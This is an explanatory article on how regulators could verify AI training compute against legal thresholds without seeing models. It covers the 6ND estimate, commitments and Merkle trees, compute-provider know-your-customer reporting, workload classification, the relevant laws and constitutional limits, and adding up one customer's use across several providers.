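# Verifying AI training compute without seeing the models: secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and threshold reporting

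## What a regulator would verify, and what has to stay hidden

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a developer's chips do to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Governments use training compute as a rough proxy for how capable a model will be, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models and developers can estimate the total before the model is tested. Some legal duties therefore begin at a compute threshold, such as one of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act.

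A regulator who wants to know whether a developer has exceeded a compute threshold mostly has to ask the developer. Inspectors could settle many doubts by reading the code, data and model, but this would expose some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets and the work of unrelated customers. To limit that exposure, researchers have proposed that compute providers report only the customers who use more than a set amount of computing, that chips certify which software they have loaded, and that developers supply mathematical proofs that a computation ran as stated. How useful each method is depends on exactly what the developer claims and how far it might go to cheat.

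### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of parameters, also called weights: numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the usual kind of model, a good approximation of the training compute C is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, another 4. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. In models that route each token through only some of their parameters, N has to mean the parameters that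 a token actually uses.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold. Suppose another developer had an identical model but falsely claimed to have trained it on 4 trillion tokens. The formula would give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The weights file would be the same size in both cases. An expert might suspect that the model was too good for 4 trillion tokens, but that would be hard to prove.

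A second way to calculate the same total is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran, and the fraction of top speed they reached (the utilisation). For example, 16,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, running at 40 percent utilisation, would need about 69 days for a run of Llama's size. This method is attractive for privacy because a compute provider knows the number of chips and days without knowing N or D, but the provider doesn't know the utilisation. If the customer says that its code was badly written and reached only 10 percent, the calculated total for the same chips and days is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is again below the threshold.

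### The parties and their secrets

The developer trains the model and makes claims about the training. The compute provider runs the data centre and rents out its chips. Some developers are their own provider. A tenant is any customer whose work runs on those chips. The verifier checks the developer's claims and may be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign state.

A developer most needs to protect its model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The architecture (how the model's parts fit together), the training code and the data are nearly as sensitive. The parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D) are also commercially sensitive, even though the legal test depends on both. A compute provider wants to protect its customer list and perhaps how much of its hardware is idle. Its customers may include hospitals, banks and rival developers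 that don't want a third party to see what they run or, in some cases, that they are customers at all. The verifier may also need to keep its questions secret if it plans to test a model for dangerous abilities, because a developer who has seen them can prepare the model for them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for auditing how AI companies divide up their computing power, includes a sample log that shows how much a single entry can reveal. One entry records 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, along with the type of work, an employee's user name, the model's internal name, the training script and the mix of web data. Entries for outside customers' work include account identifiers. An auditor needs something like this record to add up a company's compute, but it would also be valuable to a competitor.

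Some declarations are much less sensitive than others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate statements about who owns which computing clusters from statements about what ran on them. A data centre's location is of little direct use to a competitor, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Statements about what ran on the clusters are more sensitive because, in their scheme, these would cover the weights, training data, code and intermediate results of the computation. Baker and colleagues therefore want the checking to happen inside systems that take in a great deal of information and release very little, ideally only a "pass" or "fail".

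### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Verifying training means checking at least three claims: that the developer's declaration is accurate, that the work it describes obeys the rule, and that the declaration leaves nothing out. A developer can still be breaking the law when any two of these are true.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem the same way, but also split completeness by where the missing computation took place, which gives them four subgoals. The examples here all assume a rule requiring developers to notify a regulator of any run above 10^25 FLOP.

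| Claim | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | How a developer could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Declared work took place as claimed | It declares 4 trillion tokens after training on 15.6 trillion |
| Compliance | Declared work has the required properties | It declares 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP truthfully but never sent the notice |
| Completeness | All use of known data centres is accounted for | It declares one run and hides another on the same cluster |
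| Completeness | No hidden data centres or large scattered stocks of chips exist | It trains the model in a building that nobody has reported |

If all four hold, nobody has used large-scale computing power in breach of the rule. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, so their scope easily covers the imaginary 69-day run but excludes a university lab's experiments.

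A sensible cheater would break the rules where detection is least likely, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Even a flawless proof that one run used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is of little use if a second run could have gone unnoticed. Baker and colleagues add that a developer could commit violations under several subgoals, each too small to detect, that together might amount to a large one. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each subgoal at half the limit that actually matters.

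Completeness is hard to verify because a developer has to show that its chips did no work beyond what it reported. Compute accounting addresses this by accounting for everything the chips could have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware proposals, describes a design in which a separate tamper-resistant processor would monitor each AI chip, count the FLOP, identify the training data, and use compute accounting to support claims that other work did not happen. These methods can't cover a data centre that the verifier doesn't suspect exists, and finding one is as much a task for intelligence work as for computer science.

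Compliance with a plain compute threshold is fairly easy to check once the total is certain, because anybody can compare it with 10^25 operations. Other rules are harder to check, such as a requirement that the training data exclude certain biological sequences or that the model pass a safety test, because the verifier has to run a test on material it is not allowed to see. Even a perfect check establishes only that the developer followed the technical rule. Baker and colleagues note that whether a rule such as "fewer than X operations" makes anybody safer is a separate, open question.

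### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

A verifier can use old, standard tools to check a lot about data it has never seen, provided the developer committed to that data in advance.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins with 185f8db3 and looks unrelated throughout. Changing one of Llama's 405 billion parameters would change the hash of the weights file just as thoroughly.

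Suppose a developer trains a model in four stages, on 3, 5, 4 and 3.6 trillion tokens. It wants to fix these figures today and perhaps reveal one of them later. For each figure, it adds a long random number and hashes the two together to produce a commitment. Without the random number, the verifier could discover the figure by hashing every plausible value and seeing which one matched. To open a commitment, the developer reveals the figure and its random number, and the verifier repeats the hash and checks that it matches. The verifier learns nothing useful about the figure before the commitment is opened, and the developer cannot replace the figure with another.

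Four commitments are easy to store. A real training log might have millions of entries, and for that there is the Merkle tree. Call the commitments c1, c2, c3 and c4, and write H for the hash function. The developer hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

root = H( H(c1, c2), H(c3, c4) )

The developer gives the verifier only the root, a single short string. Some weeks later, the verifier asks about stage three. The developer sends the figure of 4 trillion and its random number, along with c4 and H(c1, c2). The verifier computes c3 from the figure and the random number, hashes c3 with c4 to get the right-hand half of the tree, and combines that with H(c1, c2), the left-hand half, to get the root. If this matches the root the verifier received at the start, then 4 trillion was the figure in the log at that time, and the other three figures are still secret. For a log of a million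 entries, the developer would send about 20 hashes instead of two, since each level of the tree halves the number of branches. Spot checks therefore require little data, and the developer has to commit to every entry before it knows which ones the verifier will pick.

A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The developer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. A developer that has signed and dated its root cannot later say the log belonged to someone else. When the private key is stored in a chip, the chip can sign a report of the software it has loaded, which is the basis of attestation.

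Commitments stop a developer from changing its figures later, but they don't show that the figures are true. In the toy example, the developer could have written "1 trillion" four times and the tree would still have opened correctly. A separate check has to test the figures themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines both steps in a procedure for checking one block of a training run. The procedure loads the recorded parameters into a protected part of a processor and compares their hashes with those on record. If any hash doesn't match, the check fails. Otherwise, the procedure recomputes the block and compares the result with the recorded one, allowing a small numerical tolerance because different chips can round slightly differently. Hashes can't be used for this second comparison, because a difference in the last decimal place, though harmless in training, would change a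 hash completely.

Some existing tools can check the integrity of training files but don't keep those files secret from the verifier. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records hashes and signatures while a model trains. A verifier who already has a dataset or model can upload it to confirm that it matches the record. The prototype also handles only fairly simple models for tables and images, far short of the scale of a run on thousands of chips.

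The cryptography used for verification may also become less secure over time. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies announced in December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though with no immediate and widespread threat. A June executive order had already given US agencies until 2031 to move their most important systems to digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers. A training record that somebody may want to check in ten years needs a signature scheme that will still resist forgery then. Encrypted material is at risk now, because adversaries are already collecting data they hope to decrypt later, according to a National Security Agency warning reported in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A developer that sends its encrypted weights to a foreign verifier could be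 giving an adversary a file to decrypt later.

### A regulator at home, a rival abroad

The same evidence can be nearly conclusive in one setting and close to worthless in another. A company reporting to a regulator in its own country might count compute in its own favour, leave out failed runs, or describe its utilisation in whatever way suits it. But the regulator can demand documents, visit the building and question the staff, and it probably trusts the chip's manufacturer. To fake a signed report from the hardware, the company would need engineers willing to commit a crime and keep quiet. In this setting, the technology has to make lying difficult and traceable, while legal powers and penalties provide much of the remaining assurance.

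Dean and Larsen consider their own baseline method, company logs and audits, too weak to verify a deliberate slowdown of AI development, because even a domestic company would then have a strong motive to disguise forbidden research as something else. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent.

Most of the supports for domestic verification are missing between rival states. The state under inspection controls the building and the chips, and the staff answer to its laws. It may have laboratories that can open a chip and extract the signing key, and it may even make the chips itself. Baker and colleagues hold that a verification method should work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. They expect that such a state could get around methods that rely on chips or monitoring devices until there has been substantial further research.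 They think today's versions of confidential computing, which is meant to keep work private from the machine's operator, are probably hackable.

The state under inspection has reason for distrust too, because a rival's monitoring device could be used to spy on some of its most sensitive computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also leave a state less secure. They deliberately make several worst-case assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread large training runs over many small data centres with little loss, and that treaties may have to cover military and intelligence uses of AI. On those assumptions, they judge that rules on data centre computation can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious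 effort. Given such pessimistic assumptions, this forecast is more optimistic than it may sound, but it depends on equipment that nobody has yet built and installed.

### Why demand has grown

For years, only a small group of researchers worked on this subject. It gained more prominent backers on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors.

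According to the letter, in a passage reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Harack and colleagues use the same comparison for states. Verification offers a way out because each side can make its own restraint depend on evidence of the other's.

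In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the letter by doubting whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms, but still recommended faster work on verification between "mutually distrustful parties". Lifland (2026) goes further in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, arguing that nearly every proposal for pacing, short of switching off the chips, depends on outside auditors who can confirm how a company divides its compute. The auditors would have to verify both accuracy, meaning that the compute they can see is used as the company reports, and completeness, meaning that there is no other compute.

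Official commitments are more modest so far. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies that had signed an accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The auditor will monitor the safety of their models. The White House's list of milestones does not include counting FLOP.

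## Threshold reporting by compute providers

A compute provider already knows roughly how much computing each tenant uses, because it bills for it. Under threshold reporting, the provider uses those billing records to identify tenants whose computing exceeds a set amount, and reports only those tenants to the verifier. This needs no new hardware, and nobody has to read the tenant's code. But the verifier has to trust the provider and accept an estimate that can easily be off by a factor of two.

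### Know-your-customer schemes

The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their clients, keep records and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government impose similar duties on compute providers, but only for customers who use enough computing to train a model near the frontier. Providers would verify these customers' identities, report any who match the government's description of a high risk, and refuse service to any the government has barred.

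*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which Heim and Egan (2023) submitted to the US Department of Commerce later that year, describes how a provider could apply the threshold. The provider would keep a running total of each tenant's chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. It would cut off any tenant that reached the threshold before the identity check was complete. The check would also cover the people who ultimately own or control the tenant, since they could otherwise use a shell company to rent chips without being identified.

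Banks in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Heim and Egan expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would cover very few customers. They calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million at late-2023 cloud prices.

The scheme is cheap because it covers few customers. But as Fist points out in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also afford forged documents, shell companies and disguised internet addresses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers borrow the methods banks use for their riskiest clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on them. That seems feasible for a few dozen customers, but it would only establish who is renting the chips. The provider would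 still have to work out what the customer is using them for.

### What a provider can count

Suppose a tenant rents 16,384 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, the time needed to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is

10^25 / (16,384 × 10^15) ≈ 610,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

At 40 percent utilisation, the same run takes about 18 days, but the bill doesn't show utilisation. If the tenant leaves after ten days, the provider can calculate that the tenant used at most 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, the true figure would be 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold.

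Billing data therefore give an upper bound on a tenant's compute, which is more useful for ruling out a large training run than for detecting one. Reaching 10^25 FLOP on these chips takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, so a tenant that used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold at this provider. A tenant that used more may not have trained a model at all. For example, a company could use 2.8 million chip-hours by running about 320 chips all year just to answer customers' questions with a small model.

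Even the upper bound can be too low if the provider underestimates the chip's top speed. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, but it is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and developers can do much of their training in that format. A provider that wants a true upper bound has to assume the fastest format the chip supports. For the H100, this means the provider can rule out that a tenant crossed the threshold only if the tenant used fewer than 1.4 million chip-hours, half the limit for 16-bit numbers.

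Heim and colleagues call this kind of calculation a theoretical estimate and contrast it with an empirical one, which uses measurements from the machines. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute. A provider may also be able to measure the data moving in and out of a chip's memory, the traffic between machines and the power they draw. Power is a rough guide because it does not rise in strict proportion to the arithmetic, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip.

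How much of this the provider can see depends on the rental agreement. Often the provider runs software underneath the tenant's own, which lets it observe the machine. With a "bare metal" rental, the tenant controls all the software on the machine, though the provider still runs the network. According to Heim and colleagues, a tenant would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the number of chips and hours, which the provider controls. It could disguise its power use and network traffic by changing how its program runs, but this would probably make the program less efficient.

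Even a perfect count of operations would not establish whether a tenant had crossed the legal threshold. The law applies to the training of one model, and the tenant may have trained five small ones or spent half its time on discarded experiments. Heim and colleagues therefore treat even the empirical figure as an upper bound for any single workload. They want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, partly because a high rate could reveal a tenant that splits a large run across several providers.

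### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means trying to work out what kind of job a tenant is running from measurements like these. A large training run in 2024 would typically have kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips periodically exchange updates to the model's parameters, which produces regular bursts of traffic inside the cluster, but little traffic passes between the cluster and the internet. Heim and Egan expect inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, to produce a steady flow of data to many internet addresses, with dips at night when there are fewer requests. Scientific simulations and graphics sometimes use the same chips, but Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably recognise these too.

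Heim and colleagues also describe how a provider might classify workloads. The provider lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It runs known jobs on each one and uses the recorded measurements to write simple rules or train a classifier. When a tenant rents one of these set-ups, the provider asks what the tenant intends to run, compares the answer with the classifier's output, and follows up if that output is inconclusive. In six interviews with commercial providers, Heim and colleagues heard that providers often already collect these measurements to make their services run better.

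One group trained classifiers on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and told ten AI architectures apart with 95 percent accuracy. Distinguishing training from inference is a different task. Other researchers achieved similar accuracy on different kinds of high-performance computing, sometimes using only the power draw.

Heim and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a provider would see, and they used only a few types and sizes of machine. An error rate of 5 percent may also be too high when an error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable, and the classifier is wrong about 5 percent of each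 kind. It would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50, so about five in six flagged jobs would not be reportable.

The signs of training may also change. Some developers now use a large part of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is then trained to favour the better ones. The model has to generate these attempts before each update, so much of the run could look like inference from outside. A classifier trained on older runs might fail to recognise it as training.

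A tenant that wants to deceive the classifier can also use unusual number formats, generate fake internet traffic or deliberately leave its chips partly idle. Heim and colleagues point out that each disguise wastes computing power, and that the waste could be prohibitive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. This would deter some companies, but probably not all. A disguise that made a $350 million run 10 percent more expensive would add $35 million, which a government might be willing to pay.

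Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that, for large jobs, providers could probably verify identities, estimate the amount of computing used and recognise training without access to code or data. Providers could not confirm which dataset a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking inside the job. They generally promise not to do that, and Heim and colleagues consider such routine access unacceptable. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let tenants prove such details without exposing the rest. For now, the method is suited to measuring how much computing a job uses, which is mostly what the thresholds in existing laws are based on.

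### What the law requires

Most laws with a compute threshold put the duties on the developer. The European AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that offers the model, which this table calls the developer.

| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | Who can check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the European Commission | The Commission | Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
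| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | The developer, and compute providers for foreign customers | The order set out no method | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed US cloud rule | No total set | The compute provider, for foreign customers | The Department of Commerce | Still a draft in autumn 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer, but on safety rather than its compute total | The state's attorney general can seek penalties | In force since January 2026 |
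| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | The developer | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself or through independent experts, and fining a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that supplies false figures also risks a fine. The Commission decides whether to use these powers, and the Act does not require the company that rented out the chips to report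 its own compute figure.

The United States came closer to such a system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' locations. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. Heim and colleagues noted that the order included no way to verify developers' reports, and suggested compute providers as the natural choice to do so.

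The order did involve the providers when customers were foreign. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. A cloud company that knew a foreign customer was training a large, potentially dangerous model would have 15 days to report it. The report would include the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and details of the training run.

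The proposal defined the models by what they might do, such as helping with cyberattacks, and by a size of "at least tens of billions of parameters". Fist objected that providers would need a clearer technical definition, based on something they could measure in advance. A cloud company can count chip-hours, but it has no obvious way to tell from outside whether an unfinished model will be able to help with cyberattacks.

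President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The proposed rule also rested on an order from his first term about foreign hackers' use of US cloud services, so it did not automatically lose its whole legal basis. That autumn, Lu (2025) still treated the proposed rule as a draft in *Compute Monitoring*, a law review article on the constitutional questions.

California's legislature passed a know-your-customer requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model it covered. Its successor, SB 53, has no such requirement. It sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their approach to safety and report serious incidents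 to the state. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design.

Under all three existing laws, the developer does the calculation that determines whether the law applies to it. None requires a compute provider to supply a second figure for comparison.

### What a report gives away

Supporters describe reports of total computing as harmless to trade secrets. That depends on what else is in the report. Because C = 6ND, anyone who knows the total and the number of training tokens (D) can calculate the number of parameters (N):

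N = C / (6D)

If Meta had kept the size of Llama 3.1 secret but reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 15.6 trillion tokens, a reader could have worked out that the model had about 406 billion parameters, close to the true figure of 405 billion.

The total alone reveals less, but it still allows a rough estimate of the model's size. By an old rule of thumb, developers get the most from their computing by using about 20 tokens for each parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N^2, which for Llama's total implies about 560 billion parameters. That is nearly 40 percent too high, because Meta used more than 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate would probably still be useful to a competitor.

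A yes-or-no answer to "did this tenant exceed 10^25 FLOP?" reveals much less. A "yes" is consistent with a huge range of models and includes no token count from which to calculate the model's size. It still identifies the tenant as a company doing large-scale AI work, which may itself be a secret.

Repeated answers can reveal the size of a tenant's cluster. Suppose the provider forwards the warnings at 50 and 80 percent to the regulator, each with a date and time. For the tenant with 16,384 chips, the warnings would arrive about 2.1 days apart. Dividing the 3 × 10^24 FLOP between them by that time gives 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the top speed of the whole cluster. Anyone who knows the type of chip can then work out how many the tenant has rented. A provider could avoid this by keeping the warnings to itself and reporting only once, perhaps at the end of the month.

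Detailed measurements of the chips reveal much more than a bill does. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that could use such measurements to distinguish ten model architectures, although they also class architecture among the things that a provider would almost always need code or data to verify. The ten architectures were well known and tested in a research setting, and a frontier developer's latest design would be harder to identify. Still, a regulator that collected such measurements only to check the total compute would also be collecting information about designs.

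*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also raises the safety concern that if reports leaked, developers could learn of their rivals' breakthroughs and copy them, which would speed up a race that regulators might want to slow. Fear of leaks could have the same effect, because a developer that expects to lose its secrets soon has more reason to hurry.

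A yes-or-no report also has a drawback, because the regulator has to trust whoever did the calculation. If the report included the number of chips, the dates and the measured utilisation, the regulator could look for mistakes.

### Searches and the US Constitution

In the United States, customers could challenge a reporting law under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches. Lu concludes that a law limited to usage figures would probably survive, but one that extended to encrypted data would be at serious risk of being struck down.

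The argument for usage figures relies on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the numbers a person dials, because the caller voluntarily gives them to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. The court distinguished the numbers from the conversation. Lu reasons that payment details, chip-hours and usage logs resemble the dialled numbers, whereas a customer's code and training data resemble the conversation.

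Lu argues that encryption strengthens the customer's claim to privacy because it works like a lock on a container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued the opposite, comparing encrypted text to a letter in a foreign language, which the government may lawfully translate if it can. Lu replies that others can learn a language, while an encryption key exists to keep them out. Lu also relies on more recent Supreme Court decisions about mobile phones that gave digital records more protection than older physical analogies would suggest. No court has settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud.

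The same decisions could cause problems for usage figures. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court protected records of a phone's location even though the phone company held them, partly because they revealed so much about the owner. A bill for chip-hours reveals little, but software can guess what a customer is building from a second-by-second record of network traffic, which makes such a record harder to compare with a list of telephone numbers. Lu's distinction therefore works best for the simplest form of threshold reporting.

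The Fourth Amendment generally does not restrict searches by private companies, but a company that searches mainly on the government's behalf can become its agent. Federal law requires online services to report images of child sexual abuse that they find but does not require them to look, and several appeals courts have held that services which chose to look were not government agents. Lu thinks the proposed cloud rule would have been safe for the same reason, since it required providers to report only training runs they knew about. This defence would be weaker if a law made providers do more searching.

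A provider that must report only what it knows has an incentive to avoid reports by not finding out. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a report whenever chip-hours pass a set number, since a provider would struggle to claim it didn't know how many chip-hours it had billed.

Providers might also object under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak. Lu expects courts to accept the reporting of plain facts, such as how many chips a customer used and when. A duty to judge whether a model could become dangerous would be easier to challenge because it requires an opinion. An order to build a way around customers' encryption would be easier still to challenge, since US courts have treated some computer code as protected speech. Lu acknowledges that the narrow reports most likely to survive in court also give regulators the least information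 about danger.

### When the provider is a rival or a partner

The company that rents out the chips is often a direct competitor of the AI lab using them. Fist asks whether a French AI lab would want its US cloud company to keep track of the models the lab is developing. The proposed US rule would have made this problem worse, because it covered information about training practices as well as the amount of computing.

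For plain chip-hours, the objection is weaker than it sounds, since the provider already needs them for billing. Workload classification, however, would give the provider a legal reason to study its competitors' jobs closely and let it decide which ones looked suspicious enough to report. A law could limit the damage by fixing the measurements in advance and barring the provider's own AI staff from seeing them, but customers would have to trust the provider to comply.

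A provider may also be too close to its customer to report on it reliably. Heim and colleagues point to Google, which builds data centres for its own AI, and to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. In such partnerships, both sides profit if the model succeeds, so both have a reason to report a training run as below the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest protection for whistleblowers, outside scrutiny and, where necessary, direct inspection. They would also apply the rules to companies that supply their own computing, so that a developer could not avoid them by having no outside provider. But when one company is both provider and developer, its report as a provider adds no independent evidence to its report as a developer.

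## Adding up one customer's use across several providers

A compute provider can measure only the compute used on chips that it rents out itself. Suppose a tenant uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP at provider A, 3.5 × 10^24 at provider B and 4 × 10^24 at provider C. The total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the European threshold of 10^25, but each provider sees at most 40 percent of that threshold, so all three truthfully report nothing. To close this gap, the verifier has to learn whether the sum exceeds the threshold without gathering the providers' customer records in one place.

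In banking, "structuring" means breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe two ways a tenant could do the same with a training run. The tenant can train at A for a few weeks, then copy the half-trained weights to B and continue there, which changes little except the logistics. Or it can train at all three providers at once and exchange updates over the internet. Newer training methods need far fewer of these exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and says such splitting is likely to be hard to detect unless providers share information.

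Heim and colleagues point out that very large runs are awkward to split. Hiding a run ten times the threshold would take more than ten providers, and few companies can rent out chips on that scale. This is a good argument about a run of 10^26 FLOP, but the tenant above could have stayed under the European threshold with only two providers.

Like a single provider's count, a joint total is only an upper bound on any one training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the run itself, so if a company's total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, its largest run may have used only 3 to 6 × 10^24. Such a total is a reason to question the company, but probably few companies would need to be questioned, since Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold.

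The verifier also has to decide how many months of use to add up. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, so a sum that restarted every quarter would miss a developer who spread training over several quarters. They would accept a system that only forced evaders to take three years or more, because the rest of the industry should have better models by then.

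### Passing the figures on openly

Most existing proposals for AI have providers hand over their figures as they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that cloud companies calculate each customer's FLOP, check the result against the chip-hours they billed, and report it twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. The proposal is meant for a possible future limit on how much compute foreign providers may sell to customers outside the United States. Because a customer could split its work among providers, the paper adds that they would probably need a platform for sharing information, like the one banks use to warn each other about fraud.

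Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run. These providers would report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. The identifiers wouldn't hide much. Each customer needs the same one at every provider for the records to match, and so few companies use 10^25 FLOP that an informed reader could probably guess which company it refers to.

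In 2024, Heim and colleagues called for a more private way to exchange this information. They also warned about antitrust law, because competitors would be telling each other about their customers. They did not name a protocol, and neither of the two later proposals includes a cryptographic method for adding up the figures. Nobody appears to have tried such a method on AI compute. The methods below come from fields such as web measurement, auctions and advertising, and their use by compute providers is an extrapolation.

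### Three meanings of "threshold"

Papers on private computation also use "threshold" in two senses that have nothing to do with a compute threshold.

In cryptography, a threshold is usually the number of people who must cooperate to recover a secret. A k-of-n scheme divides a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it and fewer learn nothing. To share the number 40 among three people so that any two can recover it, choose a random slope, say 7, and use the line

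f(x) = 40 + 7x (mod 101)

"Mod 101" means that the count starts again from zero at 101, as a clock does at 12. The three people receive f(1) = 47, f(2) = 54 and f(3) = 61. Any two of them can work out the line and so find the secret, f(0) = 40. One person alone has a single point, and a line through that point could give any secret. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) uses a general version of this scheme, in which a curve replaces the line when more than two people have to cooperate.

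Statisticians use "threshold" to mean a minimum number of contributors. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a design for data markets, releases a combined result only if enough participants contributed to it, so that nobody can pick out an individual. Such a rule would defeat the purpose of adding up one tenant's compute across providers, because a minimum of 20 contributors, for example, would suppress the total for any tenant with only three providers.

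### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. By the usual definition, the computation is secure if each party learns nothing beyond its own input and the result. For sums, the simplest method is additive secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random pieces that add up to it.

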